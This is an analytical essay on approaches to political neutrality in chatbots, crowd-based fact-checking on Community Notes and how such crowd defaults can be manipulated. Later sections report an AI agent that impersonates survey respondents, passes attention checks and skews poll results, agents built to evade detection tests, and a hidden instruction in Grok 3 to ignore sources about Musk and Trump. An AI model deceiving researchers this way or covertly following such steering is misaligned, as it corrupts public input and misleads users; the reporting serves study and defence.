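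| Let the model weigh the evidence | Probably a data error at first, then a clear no | Either gives the model's moral opinion or stops at the facts |

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can only approximate neutrality, and that each approximation has a drawback. It describes four methods that apply to a single reply. Refusal means not answering. Avoidance means giving related information instead, such as what ages schools serve when the user asked how much of the budget schools should get. Reasonable pluralism means presenting all the reasonable views, and output transparency means labelling a one-sided answer as one-sided.

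Refusal is safe and easy to understand, but it can keep people from information they need, such as their rights. Fisher and colleagues add that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. Refusing to address a rumour favours whatever the user has already seen. Someone who asks about Pratt's votes has probably seen the screenshot, and a chatbot that replies "I can't discuss elections" gives them nothing to check it against. Refusal does less damage on abortion if the chatbot withholds only its own verdict and still explains the law and the arguments.

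Deferring to expert bodies, which is not among Fisher and colleagues' approximations, works well in the Los Angeles case because the county has the records. But the case shows that the developer must choose the right body and consult it at the right moment. The Associated Press feed, which OpenAI and Google use for live results, gave the misleading figure for sixty seconds. A chatbot that relied on the feed alone would have confirmed the rumour until the next update.

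On abortion, expert bodies can supply only the medical and legal facts. A chatbot that adopted a professional association's position on legalisation would invite the complaint that such associations represent the views of a professional class.

### Laying out the main views

An answer with a paragraph for each side is the natural fallback for abortion. The PARETO study found that such answers usually win broad approval, though on abortion many conservatives objected to including the other side at all. Fisher and colleagues add that these answers can be long and tiring to read, and that giving opposing views equal treatment can mislead users about how credible each one is.

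That second drawback is serious in the Los Angeles case. "Some believe that Pratt received no votes, while officials attribute the figure to a delay" accurately reports what people think but leaves the user unsure about something the county's records settle.

In Fisher and colleagues' scheme, the right response depends heavily on how the chatbot classifies the question. They think it should answer questions about voting directly, discuss several viewpoints when someone asks about a conspiracy theory in good faith, and refuse when the question is manipulative. The Los Angeles claim concerns both voting and an alleged conspiracy. A user who asks "How did they get away with giving him zero?" may be manipulative, or may simply have believed the screenshot.

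Models can also present several viewpoints too often. When Fisher and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it did so in 68.8 percent of its replies, although the researchers thought these questions called for direct answers. The model is now old, and the replies were labelled by GPT-4o. In a small human check, agreement with its labels was 75 percent.

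Even models that try to present several views often leave people out. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured this for eight models. They asked 1,208 Americans to write down their views on three questions each, from a pool of 60, and to vote on statements by other participants. Software then grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. Participants also rated from 1 to 5 how far each model's reply represented their own perspective. A viewpoint counted as covered if its holders' average rating was at least 4, so that

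coverage = viewpoints covered / viewpoints found.

The average coverage score was about 0.39, and combining the best coverage from all eight models gave only 0.69. These figures may exaggerate the omissions, because people who hold the same view can disagree about whether a reply represents it. But they suggest that a reply can look balanced and still leave many readers feeling ignored.

Models that cover many views may even look less neutral. Across seven of the models, those with higher coverage tended to seem more politically slanted to raters in a separate study (correlation −0.41), though with so few models this could easily be chance. The effect of what users reveal in their questions is a better-founded concern. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models cover fewer views once they know what the user believes, so someone who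 says the election was rigged may get the least varied answer.

### Letting the model weigh the evidence

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in 2026, gives the model's own judgment a larger role. Claude should be as confident as the evidence warrants, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and should disagree with experts "when it has good reason to". The company considers vague answers meant to avoid controversy a form of dishonesty, which it calls "epistemic cowardice".

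This rule could have helped in spring 2020, when the World Health Organization was wrong about airborne spread, and in the first hour of the Los Angeles rumour, before officials had responded. One note defending the rumour put the odds of Pratt's result at "1 in trillions". The odds were, if anything, lower. If 20 percent of voters supported a candidate, the chance that none of 24,000 randomly chosen ballots would name him is 0.8 to the power of 24,000, which is effectively zero. This calculation rules out chance, but it can't distinguish fraud from a feed that hasn't finished updating, which would require no conspiracy. A careful model could have called the figure a probable data error and said which records would confirm it. Grok came fairly close when it called the result anomalous but said the data "might be incomplete".

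A model that contradicts election officials may be confidently wrong. One that makes as many mistakes on voting questions as Claude did in the autumn audit is poorly placed to overrule them. Users can look up the county's results, but they can't easily check how a model weighed its evidence. If the model departs from an official position, it should at least state that position and explain what evidence conflicts with it.

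Anthropic doesn't want Claude to settle moral disputes in the same way. On political topics, Claude should generally not offer its opinions unless asked, and should present several perspectives where there is no consensus. The constitution therefore combines two fallbacks by having Claude weigh the evidence about the vote count but present the different views on abortion.

The choice of fallback depends on whose consensus counts. Officials who examined the Los Angeles records agreed, while the people rating the notes did not. If public disagreement counts as a lack of empirical consensus, Claude would have to present the rumour as one perspective among several. Anthropic probably means consensus among people who have examined the evidence, and the fact that it separately requires factual accuracy supports that reading. But a developer who adopts that reading has largely gone back to relying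 on expert bodies.

### Which views deserve a mention

Even on abortion, an answer can't include every view. Fisher and colleagues take the term "reasonable pluralism" from the political philosopher John Rawls and note that he deliberately left "reasonable" vague. Someone has to define the word precisely before a model can apply it.

One proposal is to include a view once enough people hold it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) counts an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The second condition lets the public decide instead of experts, which should appeal to critics of class capture. But it sets no threshold, and any threshold would have odd results. For example, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints on gun control. About 61 percent of participants wanted stricter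 laws, while about 5 percent held a compromise position that accepted some regulation but affirmed gun rights, which a 10 percent cutoff would exclude.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also offer a version of their score that avoids a cutoff by weighting each viewpoint by how many people hold it. A reply that covers only those two views on guns gets 2/6, or 0.33, on the ordinary score and 0.66 on the weighted one. Weighting reduces the penalty for omitting rare views but also makes it easy to neglect minorities. Replies that satisfied only the largest group on each question would average 0.52, higher than seven of the eight models.

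Stray and colleagues suggest another method for future work: using software to pick a small set of positions that represents the population in proportion. Roughly, if an answer has room for four views, any quarter of the population that shares a view should find it represented, so the share a group needs depends on the answer's length. This could improve on how their own study handled abortion, where they divided people by whether they thought it should be legal or illegal in all or most cases. Someone who accepts abortion early in pregnancy but not later may find that neither side represents their view.

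All these methods start from a list of views, and whoever compiles it has a good deal of power. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes two measures for checking an answer against the list. Coverage is the share of the listed views that the answer includes, and validity is the share of the answer's views that are on the list. If the list has four views and the answer gives five, three of which match, coverage is 3/4 and validity is 3/5. Validity stops a model from raising its score by adding views that nobody holds. But if the list comes from a survey of what people believe, a popular falsehood will be on it, and repeating the falsehood will improve both scores.

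The Los Angeles rumour might well have made such a list. Its 25 million views don't show how many people believed it, but a survey could have found that a large minority did. Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out questions of factual recall. A chatbot can't choose its questions, so it needs to separate mentioning a view from treating it as credible. A widely held belief is worth addressing because users are likely to have heard it, but the evidence should determine how the chatbot describes it. Here, the answer could explain that a real screenshot started the rumour, then state that Pratt gained 21,870 votes across the two updates.

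## Do these methods escape the influence of the educated class?

The people who choose which views an answer should cover are usually graduates. Critics of expert authority hope that agreement between opponents, deliberation or public rule-making will pass that choice to ordinary people. But a procedure open to everyone can still favour graduates. They may be the ones who take part, write the questions or produce the sources that participants rely on. The procedure may also leave out disagreements between graduates and everyone else.

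### Who takes part

The organisers of these exercises balanced their participants on different things, and most did not report education.

| Exercise | What the organisers balanced | Participants' education |
|---|---|---|
| Community Notes | Nothing; contributors volunteer | Unknown |
| PARETO study | Political affiliation | Not reported |
| Meta forum, United States | Age, gender, race and education, by weighting | 68% had some tertiary education before weighting |
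| Anthropic and CIP constitution | Age, gender, income and geography | Not reported |

Outsiders can't find out how educated Community Notes contributors are, because they are anonymous. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* analyses all 2,750,917 notes written up to June 1, 2026, but the public data identify each writer only by a code.

Volunteer fact-checking probably favours people who have spare time and are used to looking things up. In *Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages*, Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo compare Community Notes with Wikipedia, which also depends on volunteers. Wikipedia's contributors are disproportionately white, Western, educated and male, and at the end of 2024 only 20 percent of its biographies were of women. Rating a note takes much less effort than writing an encyclopaedia article, so raters may be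 a broader group than Wikipedia's contributors. Note writers may not be, because X lets people write notes only after their ratings have helped five notes reach a verdict, which is harder for someone who often disagrees with the other raters.

For the Meta forum, YouGov first interviewed 4,082 Americans, of whom 1,357 were interested in taking part, 968 were invited and 393 took part. Across all four countries, 9.4 percent of those first interviewed took part. Among the American participants, 68 percent had some tertiary education (college or university). Chang and colleagues seem to have calculated this figure before weighting, because it equals exactly 269 of the 393.

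That figure is less lopsided than it sounds, because roughly 60 percent of American adults have at least some college education, according to the Census Bureau. The German sample was probably less representative, since 65 percent had the Abitur, the school qualification for university entry, which most German adults lack. In Brazil only 23 percent had any tertiary education.

Weighting by education makes people without college count for more in the final percentages, but it can't change who spoke in the group discussions. An average group of ten Americans would have had about three members without any college education. The other seven probably supplied most of the arguments the group heard.

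Still, the results don't fit the idea that expert sources did well only because so many participants were educated. After deliberation, both proposals for expert sources had less support in the United States than in Brazil, where far fewer participants had been to university. Four countries are too few to settle the matter, and they differ in much besides schooling.

Interest in technology may have skewed the sample more than education did. Nearly 60 percent of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar. Seven months earlier, 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT and few had tried it, according to a Pew survey that Huang and colleagues cite. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes the same problem in ten public-input projects that the company funded. Some teams found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about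 AI, and most struggled to recruit people with little access to digital technology.

For the 2023 constitution, Huang and colleagues admitted only people who said they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. They used this filter because pilots without it attracted more spam. But people who follow news about a new technology are probably more educated than average, and the researchers set no quota for education to correct this.

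They did balance income, but income is a poor substitute for education. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) describes a dataset for testing bridging systems and reports a survey of seven of the people who rated its material. All seven had a degree, and three had a master's. Of the six who gave their household income, two reported less than $50,000 and none reported more than $100,000. This group might have counted as reasonably mixed under an income quota. Al-Gharbi's symbolic capitalists owe their standing to knowledge and credentials rather than wealth, so a check for class capture has to include education and preferably occupation.

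### A class divide that bridging can miss

Even a crowd with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans can hide a division between graduates and everyone else. Suppose the two parties rate a note alike, but in each party graduates give it an average of 0.95 and non-graduates give it 0.2. As in the earlier examples, the overall mean is 0.4 and the penalties and rater intercepts don't matter. Since the parties agree, the viewpoint axis explains nothing. If graduates make up a share g of the raters in each party, then

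note intercept = 0.95g + 0.2(1 − g) − 0.4 = 0.75g − 0.2.

The table also includes a second note with the opposite appeal, which non-graduates rate 0.95 and graduates rate 0.2.

| Graduates among raters in each party | Note that graduates like | Note that non-graduates like |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.475, shown | −0.125, rated not helpful |
| 40% | 0.10, hidden | 0.25, hidden |

When 90 percent of raters are graduates, the algorithm shows the graduates' note as one that both parties support. That is accurate for these raters, but the two parties would not both support the note in a crowd where most people lacked a degree. The note passes the 0.40 threshold as long as graduates make up at least 80 percent of each party's raters.

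The algorithm learns its axis from the ratings, so it could in principle detect the class divide, but it is unlikely to here. If only one rater in ten lacks a degree, disagreements between the classes explain little of the variation in ratings, and party will probably remain the main axis. The filter that drops raters who often disagree with provisional verdicts could then remove some of the few non-graduates.

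These numbers are invented, and no published analysis shows that real ratings divide this way. Most successful notes correct something specific, such as the date of a photograph, and education has little to do with whether people accept such corrections. The risk is greater for a chatbot's answer on immigration or trade, where graduates in both parties may share assumptions that other people don't.

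Existing measures of success would not detect the educated class's influence. Collective Dialogues, one of the teams OpenAI funded, worked with American participants to produce guidelines for AI assistants, including one on vaccine information. Every guideline had over 72 percent support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans. That is impressive agreement on a divisive subject, but results by party don't show whether people without degrees agreed.

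### Quotas, weights and extra axes

Developers who use paid panels can set quotas for education. Stray and colleagues recruited 45 percent conservatives, 15 percent moderates and 40 percent liberals. When conservatives proved harder to find, they raised only the conservatives' payment, from $2.25 to $3.00. A developer could do the same for people without degrees. The quotas would have to apply within each political side, or most of the non-graduates might end up on one side.

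Weighting works without recruiting anyone else, but it is a poor remedy for a very skewed sample. If graduates are 90 percent of the raters and 40 percent of the population, each non-graduate has to count as 6 people and each graduate as about 0.44. This brings the note in the example down to its proper intercept of 0.10. But in a group of ten raters, the one non-graduate would decide 60 percent of the score. The effective sample size is

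(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights),

which for 100 such raters is about 26. X could not do even this with the data it publishes, because nothing in them shows a rater's education.

A second axis could capture the class divide. With graduates at one end and non-graduates at the other, the note in the example would have an intercept of (0.95 + 0.2) / 2 − 0.4 = 0.175, whatever the mix of raters, and would stay hidden. X already has a separate model for certain topics, which might pick up a division that a general axis misses. When Twitter's researchers tried a second axis in the pilot, it barely improved the predictions. Class may hardly affect how people rate notes, or the pilot's 500 or so initial contributors may have been too alike for an effect to show.

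Each extra axis gives more groups the power to block a note, so fewer true notes pass. In the earlier example of two sides that err independently, both sides endorsed 64 percent of true notes. With four such groups, for instance graduates and non-graduates in each party, the share falls to 41 percent. A platform might accept that loss for Community Notes, but a chatbot would need its fallback even more often.

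Dividing people by issue, as Stray and colleagues do, helps when a dispute doesn't follow party lines, but it doesn't reveal a class divide. Supporters and opponents of labour unions both include graduates and non-graduates, so an educated sample can skew both sides in the same way. A developer who repeated the PARETO study could check for this with little extra work by adding a question about education and seeing whether the winning answers still won among people without degrees.

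### Which sources the crowd relies on

A perfectly representative crowd might still depend on the work of graduates. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which 55 percent of the links in notes went to news sites, 18 percent to research, and 9 percent each to social media and encyclopaedias. Nearly three quarters of the links therefore led to the work of journalists and researchers, two of the professions that critics of class capture complain about most.

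That analysis put links to fact-checkers at only 1.2 percent. Borenstein and colleagues counted them again in 664,000 English notes written up to January 2025, using a longer list of organisations that included newspapers' fact-checking desks. At least 5 percent of the notes linked to a fact-checker. The share was 7 percent among notes rated helpful and 1 percent among notes rated unhelpful.

These figures show how much better such notes do. By Bayes' rule,

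P(helpful | fact-check link) / P(helpful) = P(fact-check link | helpful) / P(fact-check link) = 7% / 5% = 1.4.

A note with a fact-check link is thus about 1.4 times as likely to succeed as the average note. Stewart and colleagues cite a report by the Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita with almost the same ratio, in which 12 percent of notes that cite a fact-check were published, compared with 8.3 percent of all notes. The link may not be the cause, because professional fact-checkers tend to check claims that have a clear answer, and notes on those claims would probably do better even without the link.

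Borenstein and colleagues conclude that successful notes rely heavily on professional fact-checking, while Stewart and colleagues call the reliance minimal. Stewart and colleagues are closer to the truth about notes in general, since 93 percent of helpful English notes cite no fact-checker. Borenstein and colleagues have a better case on conspiracy theories and other broad narratives, where notes cite fact-checkers about twice as often. Refuting a theory about a secret plot takes much more research than showing that a photograph is old, which takes only one link.

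This could be capture or just good evidence, but some of it could be deference. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025) suggests that raters may not be motivated to check a note's claims themselves, so a link makes them more confident. This resembles Bourdieu's academic capital, in which people defer to a credential without examining the work behind it.

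But raters don't automatically defer to fact-checkers. In a sample of 20,000 notes with at least 50 ratings each, Borenstein and colleagues found that raters were more likely to praise the sources of notes with fact-check links, and also more likely to call those sources missing or unreliable. Notes that cite fact-checkers still succeed more often. Since success requires approval from both political sides, some people who usually disagree must have found these notes convincing.

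For the claims in the notes, the citations look more like good evidence than signs of capture. County election records are evidence about an election even if everyone who compiled them has a degree. And a public that chose expert sources after considering the alternatives would not have been captured by them.

The class problem lies more in what evidence exists to cite. Wikipedia requires published sources and excludes first-hand experience and oral testimony. Stewart and colleagues point out that this marginalises indigenous knowledge that people pass on by word of mouth. Meta's rule that every note must include a link has a similar effect. A warehouse worker may know that a company's claim about rest breaks is false, but can't easily prove it in a note until a journalist reports it. If journalists' backgrounds affect which stories they pursue, as al-Gharbi argues, the notes will have the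 same gaps as the reporting.

### Who writes the questions and the rules

Professionals also decide what the public votes on. Stray and colleagues chose their 20 issues by hand, guided by earlier research and by surveys of what Americans consider the country's main problems. The list includes unions, the minimum wage, taxes on the wealthy, student debt and a universal basic income, as well as culture-war issues. The researchers suggest future studies could find issues by analysing surveys, legislative votes or statements that the public writes. The last option gives the public the most control, because pollsters write surveys and politicians decide what legislatures vote on.

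The Meta forum gave its participants less control, because the proposals and the arguments for and against them were ready before anyone met. An organiser could have one random sample of people propose the subjects, then have another sample deliberate on them.

In the 2023 constitution exercise, the public wrote most of the statements, but the researchers' moderation may have favoured some writers over others. Removing garbled statements was reasonable, but it probably excluded contributions from people with less schooling more often than those from others. Huang and colleagues rewrote statements where they could, turning "Never sexually harass", for instance, into a full sentence about the AI and its users.

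The final text is nevertheless the best evidence that participants did more than approve the professionals' ideas. Anthropic's own constitution has four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures, and another that mentions "microaggressions". The public constitution has none of these. It calls for replies that are friendly, easy to understand, and neither "scary" nor "nasty". None of the opening statements the researchers supplied about marginalised communities, historical injustices or non-Western perspectives appears in the final version.

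The published results can't show whether these statements failed because ordinary people rejected the language of graduates or because the statements divided left from right. Huang and colleagues chose not to analyse the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly because they did not want to claim to speak for particular groups. Those are good reasons, but without that analysis nobody can tell whether Polis' two opinion groups differed in education, or whether people without degrees supported the final rules as strongly as graduates did.

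### Does equal approval preserve existing power?

Better sampling would not satisfy critics who object to treating the two sides equally. Stray and colleagues take this objection from the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, who argues that when one group dominates another, rules that treat both alike preserve the existing order. In an answer about the minimum wage, equal treatment would give the same weight to an employer who risks lower profits and a worker who can't pay the rent. An answer that satisfied both might favour the employer, who needs change less.

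Stray and colleagues point out that groups with less power are often minorities, and that maximum equal approval gives the smaller side more weight per person. If 20 percent of people are on one side and 80 percent on the other, each member of the smaller side counts four times as much. This helps less powerful groups when they are the smaller side. But maximum equal approval defines sides by opinion, not status, and powerful people can hold a minority opinion too. If most people want higher taxes on the wealthy, the extra weight goes to the side that includes many of the wealthiest.

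The researchers also argue that favouring one side, even the weaker, would drive the other away from the shared source that neutrality is meant to preserve. This is their best argument, because it follows directly from what they want neutral AI to do. But it doesn't show that neutral answers are fair to the weaker side, since people can trust a source that serves them badly. The researchers don't ask every system to be neutral, so a union or a tenants' group could still run a chatbot that openly takes its side.

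They also argue that people often disagree about who has power, so it is sensible to start by treating the sides alike. In the dispute over class capture, for example, conservative critics see universities and the press as the dominant group, while many professors and journalists would point to billionaires and the White House. A developer who tried to correct for power would first have to take a position on this.

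But some imbalances are hard to dispute. One of the 20 PARETO issues was whether to relax child labour laws so teenagers could work longer hours. The participants were adults, so the people the laws protect had no say on either side. Stray and colleagues concede that equal approval may not always be the right measure and leave the exceptions to future work. An obvious exception would be an issue where the people most affected can't take part.

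### Which parts of the complaint each method meets

The class-capture complaint was that experts are wrong, present value judgments as facts, and are unrepresentative. The methods differ in how fully they address each claim.

| Method | Experts are wrong | Values presented as facts | Experts are unrepresentative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Notes | Partly | Partly | Unknown |
| Maximum equal approval | Weakly | Largely | Partly |
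| Deliberative polling | Weakly | Largely | Largely in principle, partly in the Meta forum |
| Collective constitution | No | Partly | Partly |

None of the methods does much about expert error. Community Notes does the most, because sceptical raters can block a claim that rests on a doubtful source, but they can't supply a better source if none exists. Readers who approve of a chatbot's answer haven't necessarily checked it. Deliberators can question experts who disagree with one another, but they still learn most of the facts from briefings that experts have vetted. A constitution can require a model to be accurate, but it doesn't improve the evidence the model has.

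These methods work best against value judgments that experts present as facts. If a chatbot calls one side of the birthright citizenship debate "deeply difficult to defend", people on that side can rate the answer poorly, and a developer who wants equal approval from both sides has to change it. In a deliberative poll, experts inform the participants but leave the value judgments to them. Community Notes can stop a partisan verdict from appearing but offers little to replace it, and a constitution that calls for balance only in general terms leaves the meaning of balance up to the model. All of these protections fail when nearly everyone in the sample shares the same value, as graduates in both parties might.

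Deliberative polling has the best design for representation, because a true random sample would include people without degrees in the right proportion. The Meta forum's sample fell short of this standard, though its organisers measured education and weighted for it. The PARETO study and the 2023 constitution drew on a much wider group than an AI company's staff, but neither reports whether that group included enough people without degrees. Community Notes replaced a small group of known professionals with a large group of unknown volunteers. It may well be less dominated by graduates than a newsroom, but X would have to survey its contributors to find out.

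## How crowd-based defaults can be manipulated

Community Notes contributors are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether a rater is an interested volunteer, a campaign worker or one of many accounts run by the same person. A developer who based a chatbot's defaults on ratings or survey answers would need to know how easily a determined group could change those defaults.

### What bridging stops and what it doesn't

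Bridging is good at stopping simple vote-stuffing. In the earlier example, adding a thousand accounts to the only side that liked Note A would leave its score at 0.1, far below the 0.40 it needed.

Accounts that pose as opponents are a bigger problem. The algorithm places raters on the viewpoint axis by their past ratings alone, so a group could build rating histories that make some of its accounts look like the other side. In the simplified formula, Note A passes if its opponents' average rating reaches 0.6. If ten real opponents have rated it 0, fifteen fake ones can raise the average to 0.6 by rating it 1.

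Hiding a note can be much easier. Note B passed with 0.9 from one side and 0.8 from the other. If the 0.8 came from ten people, two more on that side who rate the note 0 would lower its score from 0.45 to about 0.38 and hide it. They wouldn't need to disguise themselves, since they could be real partisans who dislike the note.

### A simulation of hostile raters

Nobody has a list of which real notes deserve to appear, so it is hard to count the algorithm's mistakes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by simulating 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. Each note had a true helpfulness and a political lean, and each rater had a leniency and a political lean. The simulated raters produced about 1.84 million ratings by a rule like the algorithm's own formula, with some randomness. The researchers matched the mix of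 ratings to real data and ran X's published code on the simulated ratings.

Even when all raters were honest and unpolarised, the algorithm hid roughly 30 to 40 percent of the helpful notes. In a smaller test where everyone rated every note, it hid only 1.3 percent, so a shortage of ratings probably explains much of the loss.

The researchers then added "bad raters", who rated normally except that they tended to mark down notes that deserved to appear. When bad raters targeted every helpful note and reached about 12 percent of all raters, the system hid all the helpful notes and showed only a few unhelpful ones. The breakdown was sudden because X's filter removes people who often disagree with the provisional verdicts. While bad raters were rare, the filter removed most of them. Above about 12 percent, they changed the verdicts and no longer stood out.

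Coordinated raters had to make up about 20 percent of all raters to suppress only the notes that leaned one way. The share of targeted notes that appeared then fell from around 20 percent to around 1 percent, while notes that leaned the other way were unaffected. Under less favourable assumptions about how polarised the honest raters were and whose notes they chose to rate, 5 percent was enough to hide nine in ten of the targeted helpful notes. This result is the most worrying for politics because users might see corrections of only one party's claims, even if every correction they saw was accurate and approved by both sides.

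Five percent of the roughly 1.15 million raters in the real data would be about 58,000 people, though a group that cared about only a few notes would need far fewer. The simulated bad raters also had an unrealistic advantage, because they knew exactly which notes deserved to appear. The test covered the core formula and the filter but not X's other defences. The range of 5 to 20 percent therefore describes a simplified system, and the live one may be harder to manipulate.

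### The price of moving one note

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), presented at a machine learning conference in July, examines attacks on single notes. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, so the study is partly a company's test of its own product.

The researchers ran a simulation using real ratings that X had published in January 2025. In it, 100 invented accounts acquired positions across most of the viewpoint axis. The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings would lift each hidden note less than two weeks old above 0.40. They did not alter any notes on the live platform. The table gives the share of these notes that fewer than ten extra ratings could lift past that threshold.

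| Note's score before the attack | Using positions the invented accounts reached | Using the full range of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lowest half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all hidden notes) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7 percent assumes that attackers can reach more extreme positions than the simulated accounts did, so the 7.0 percent figure is better supported. The first row is reassuring because no note that raters had clearly rejected could be rescued with this little effort, but mediocre notes close to the threshold are vulnerable.

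Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score, which they consider undesirable. For example, if everyone who has rated a note is on the left and likes it, and someone on the far left then rejects it, the formula shifts its estimate of the note's appeal towards the centre.

They estimated the cost of moving one note with ten accounts at $3 a month each and ten ratings at 5 cents each:

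(10 × $3) + (10 × $0.05) = $30.50.

Nearly all of this is the cost of keeping accounts, because X requires each rater to verify a phone number.

The estimate covers only the core formula. X also searches for accounts that rate together suspiciously often and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 percent of raters. Both checks work best against groups that reuse their accounts. Another rule requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side, which does little against accounts that already imitate both sides.

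After finding the weakness, the team added a stronger check. X asks some contributors, whom attackers can't choose, to rate particular notes. It now recalculates each note's score from those requested ratings alone and keeps the note hidden if the result differs too much from the ordinary score. The researchers estimate from a cost model, not from measurements, that sampling 1 percent of accounts would force an attacker to keep 100 times as many, raising the price to about $3,000. A government or a well-funded campaign could easily pay that, though running a thousand accounts without detection is harder than paying for them.

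A manipulated note might not last, either, since many more contributors see it once it appears and can rate it down.

### Evidence from the live system

There is much less evidence about real campaigns. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes Telegram users trying to push displayed notes back to "needs more ratings". This shows that people attempt the easier kind of attack, but not how often they succeed.

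The best-known accusation came from X's owner, Elon Musk, who wrote on February 20, 2025 that governments and legacy media were increasingly gaming Community Notes and that he was "working to fix this". He offered no evidence, according to *Elon Musk says he's going to 'fix' Community Notes on X* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Musk was replying to a post defending the claim that only 4 percent of Ukrainians approved of President Volodymyr Zelensky. In a recent poll by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, 57 percent had said they trusted Zelensky, and CJR's *Will Elon Musk Break with Community Notes?* (2025) reports that several other surveys put his approval in the 50s or 60s. Community Notes would probably have corrected the 4 percent claim even if nobody had manipulated it.

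Notes on Musk's own posts also disappeared. CJR's researchers found at least five such notes in the week to February 23, but only two were still visible when CJR published. This doesn't prove that he intervened, because notes can also lose their status through the normal rating process.

In May 2025 X released a "Robustness Update" to Community Notes, which detects unusual patterns between note writers and raters and stops suspicious ratings from helping a note to appear. The announcement quoted in BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025) names no government or news organisation. Selvam and colleagues later showed that the system could be gamed, but their study contains no evidence for Musk's claim about who was gaming it.

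### Who writes the AI notes

Accounts can also influence Community Notes by writing notes, without any fake ratings. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined public data from September 2025 to March 2026. Only 24 active AI accounts wrote 7.4 percent of all notes (31,464) and 13.9 percent of the notes that users saw. AI's monthly share grew from 0.2 to 12.7 percent. Seven of the accounts wrote more than 2,000 notes each, while only one human writer passed 1,000.

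The think tank R Street worried about a handful of AI operators whose identities and models the public doesn't know. It expected AI to write 10 to 20 percent of notes by mid-2026, but X, now the largest operator, wrote 41 percent of proposed notes in June with its own Community Writer.

Raters approved AI-written notes more often than human-written ones, even on politics, but they judge notes one at a time. An operator who corrected only Democrats' false claims, or only Republicans', could win approval from raters on both sides for every note and still leave users with a distorted picture of who spreads falsehoods.

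A note can mislead people even if raters never approve it. In October 2025 an AI writer proposed a note wrongly saying that a new MSNBC video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that the note never passed the bridging test, but screenshots of it spread and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post he later deleted.

### Survey respondents who aren't people

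Many public-input exercises recruit participants online, which exposes them to a related threat. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that answers surveys as a person with a given age, income, education and politics. The agent passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention-check trials, and its operator could instruct it to push a poll's results in a chosen direction.

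The agent also adjusted its answers to fit the education level of the person it was playing. It named 95.5 percent of state capitals correctly when playing someone with a postgraduate degree, but 30 percent when playing someone who hadn't finished high school. Quotas for people without degrees would therefore not keep such agents out.

A fairly small number could change which answer wins. In the PARETO study, conservatives gave GPT's balanced answers an average of 0.68 and its default answers 0.60. Suppose agents posing as conservatives made up a tenth of that group, rated every balanced answer 0 and rated every default 1. The averages would become

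balanced: 0.9 × 0.68 + 0.1 × 0 ≈ 0.61
default: 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64

and the default would come out ahead among conservatives.

The number of AI agents now taking surveys varies by platform. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first looked for tests that real people rarely fail. Only 2.4 percent of the people they surveyed in person failed any of the five best tests. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on a service that uses Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been people pasting in text.

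Respondents who failed were also much more accepting of using AI to complete surveys. This kind of contamination is a particular problem for exercises that ask the public how AI should behave.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing one survey is much easier than staying on a platform that tracks accounts and devices over time. One of them works for Prolific, but the low failure rate on Prolific fits their argument. Survey fraud is also older than AI agents. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global industry of people who take surveys for money, some of whom trade worker identification numbers.

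Zhang and colleagues are reassured by the cost of evading their tests. One expert who knew the tests in advance built an agent that they never detected, but running it cost $6.23 per survey, and each survey paid only $1. That loss would deter someone who wanted to make money, but not someone who wanted to change the result, since a hundred fake responses would cost about $620. Deliberative polls are probably safer for now, because their participants spend hours talking to one another in person or on video.

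### What owners and sponsors can change

The owner of a system can manipulate it without fake accounts. X could hide Note B, which scored 0.45, by raising the threshold to 0.50. It could also change who may rate, which ratings count or which sources a note may cite. According to the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), Meta's users can't add notes to advertisements. An advertiser can therefore pay to spread a false claim that volunteers can't correct with a note.

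Musk has reportedly used X's engineers for his own benefit before. In 2023, engineers deployed code to boost his posts after his post about the Super Bowl got fewer views than one by President Biden, according to a Platformer report that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites.

In February 2025, users who turned on Grok 3's "Think" setting, which displays the model's reasoning, found that it had instructions to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's head of engineering said that an employee had made the change without asking and that the team had undone it. A single line of instructions can override whatever a model has learned from public ratings. X's published code and data would help outsiders notice a new threshold for notes, but they noticed the instruction to Grok only because the model displayed it.

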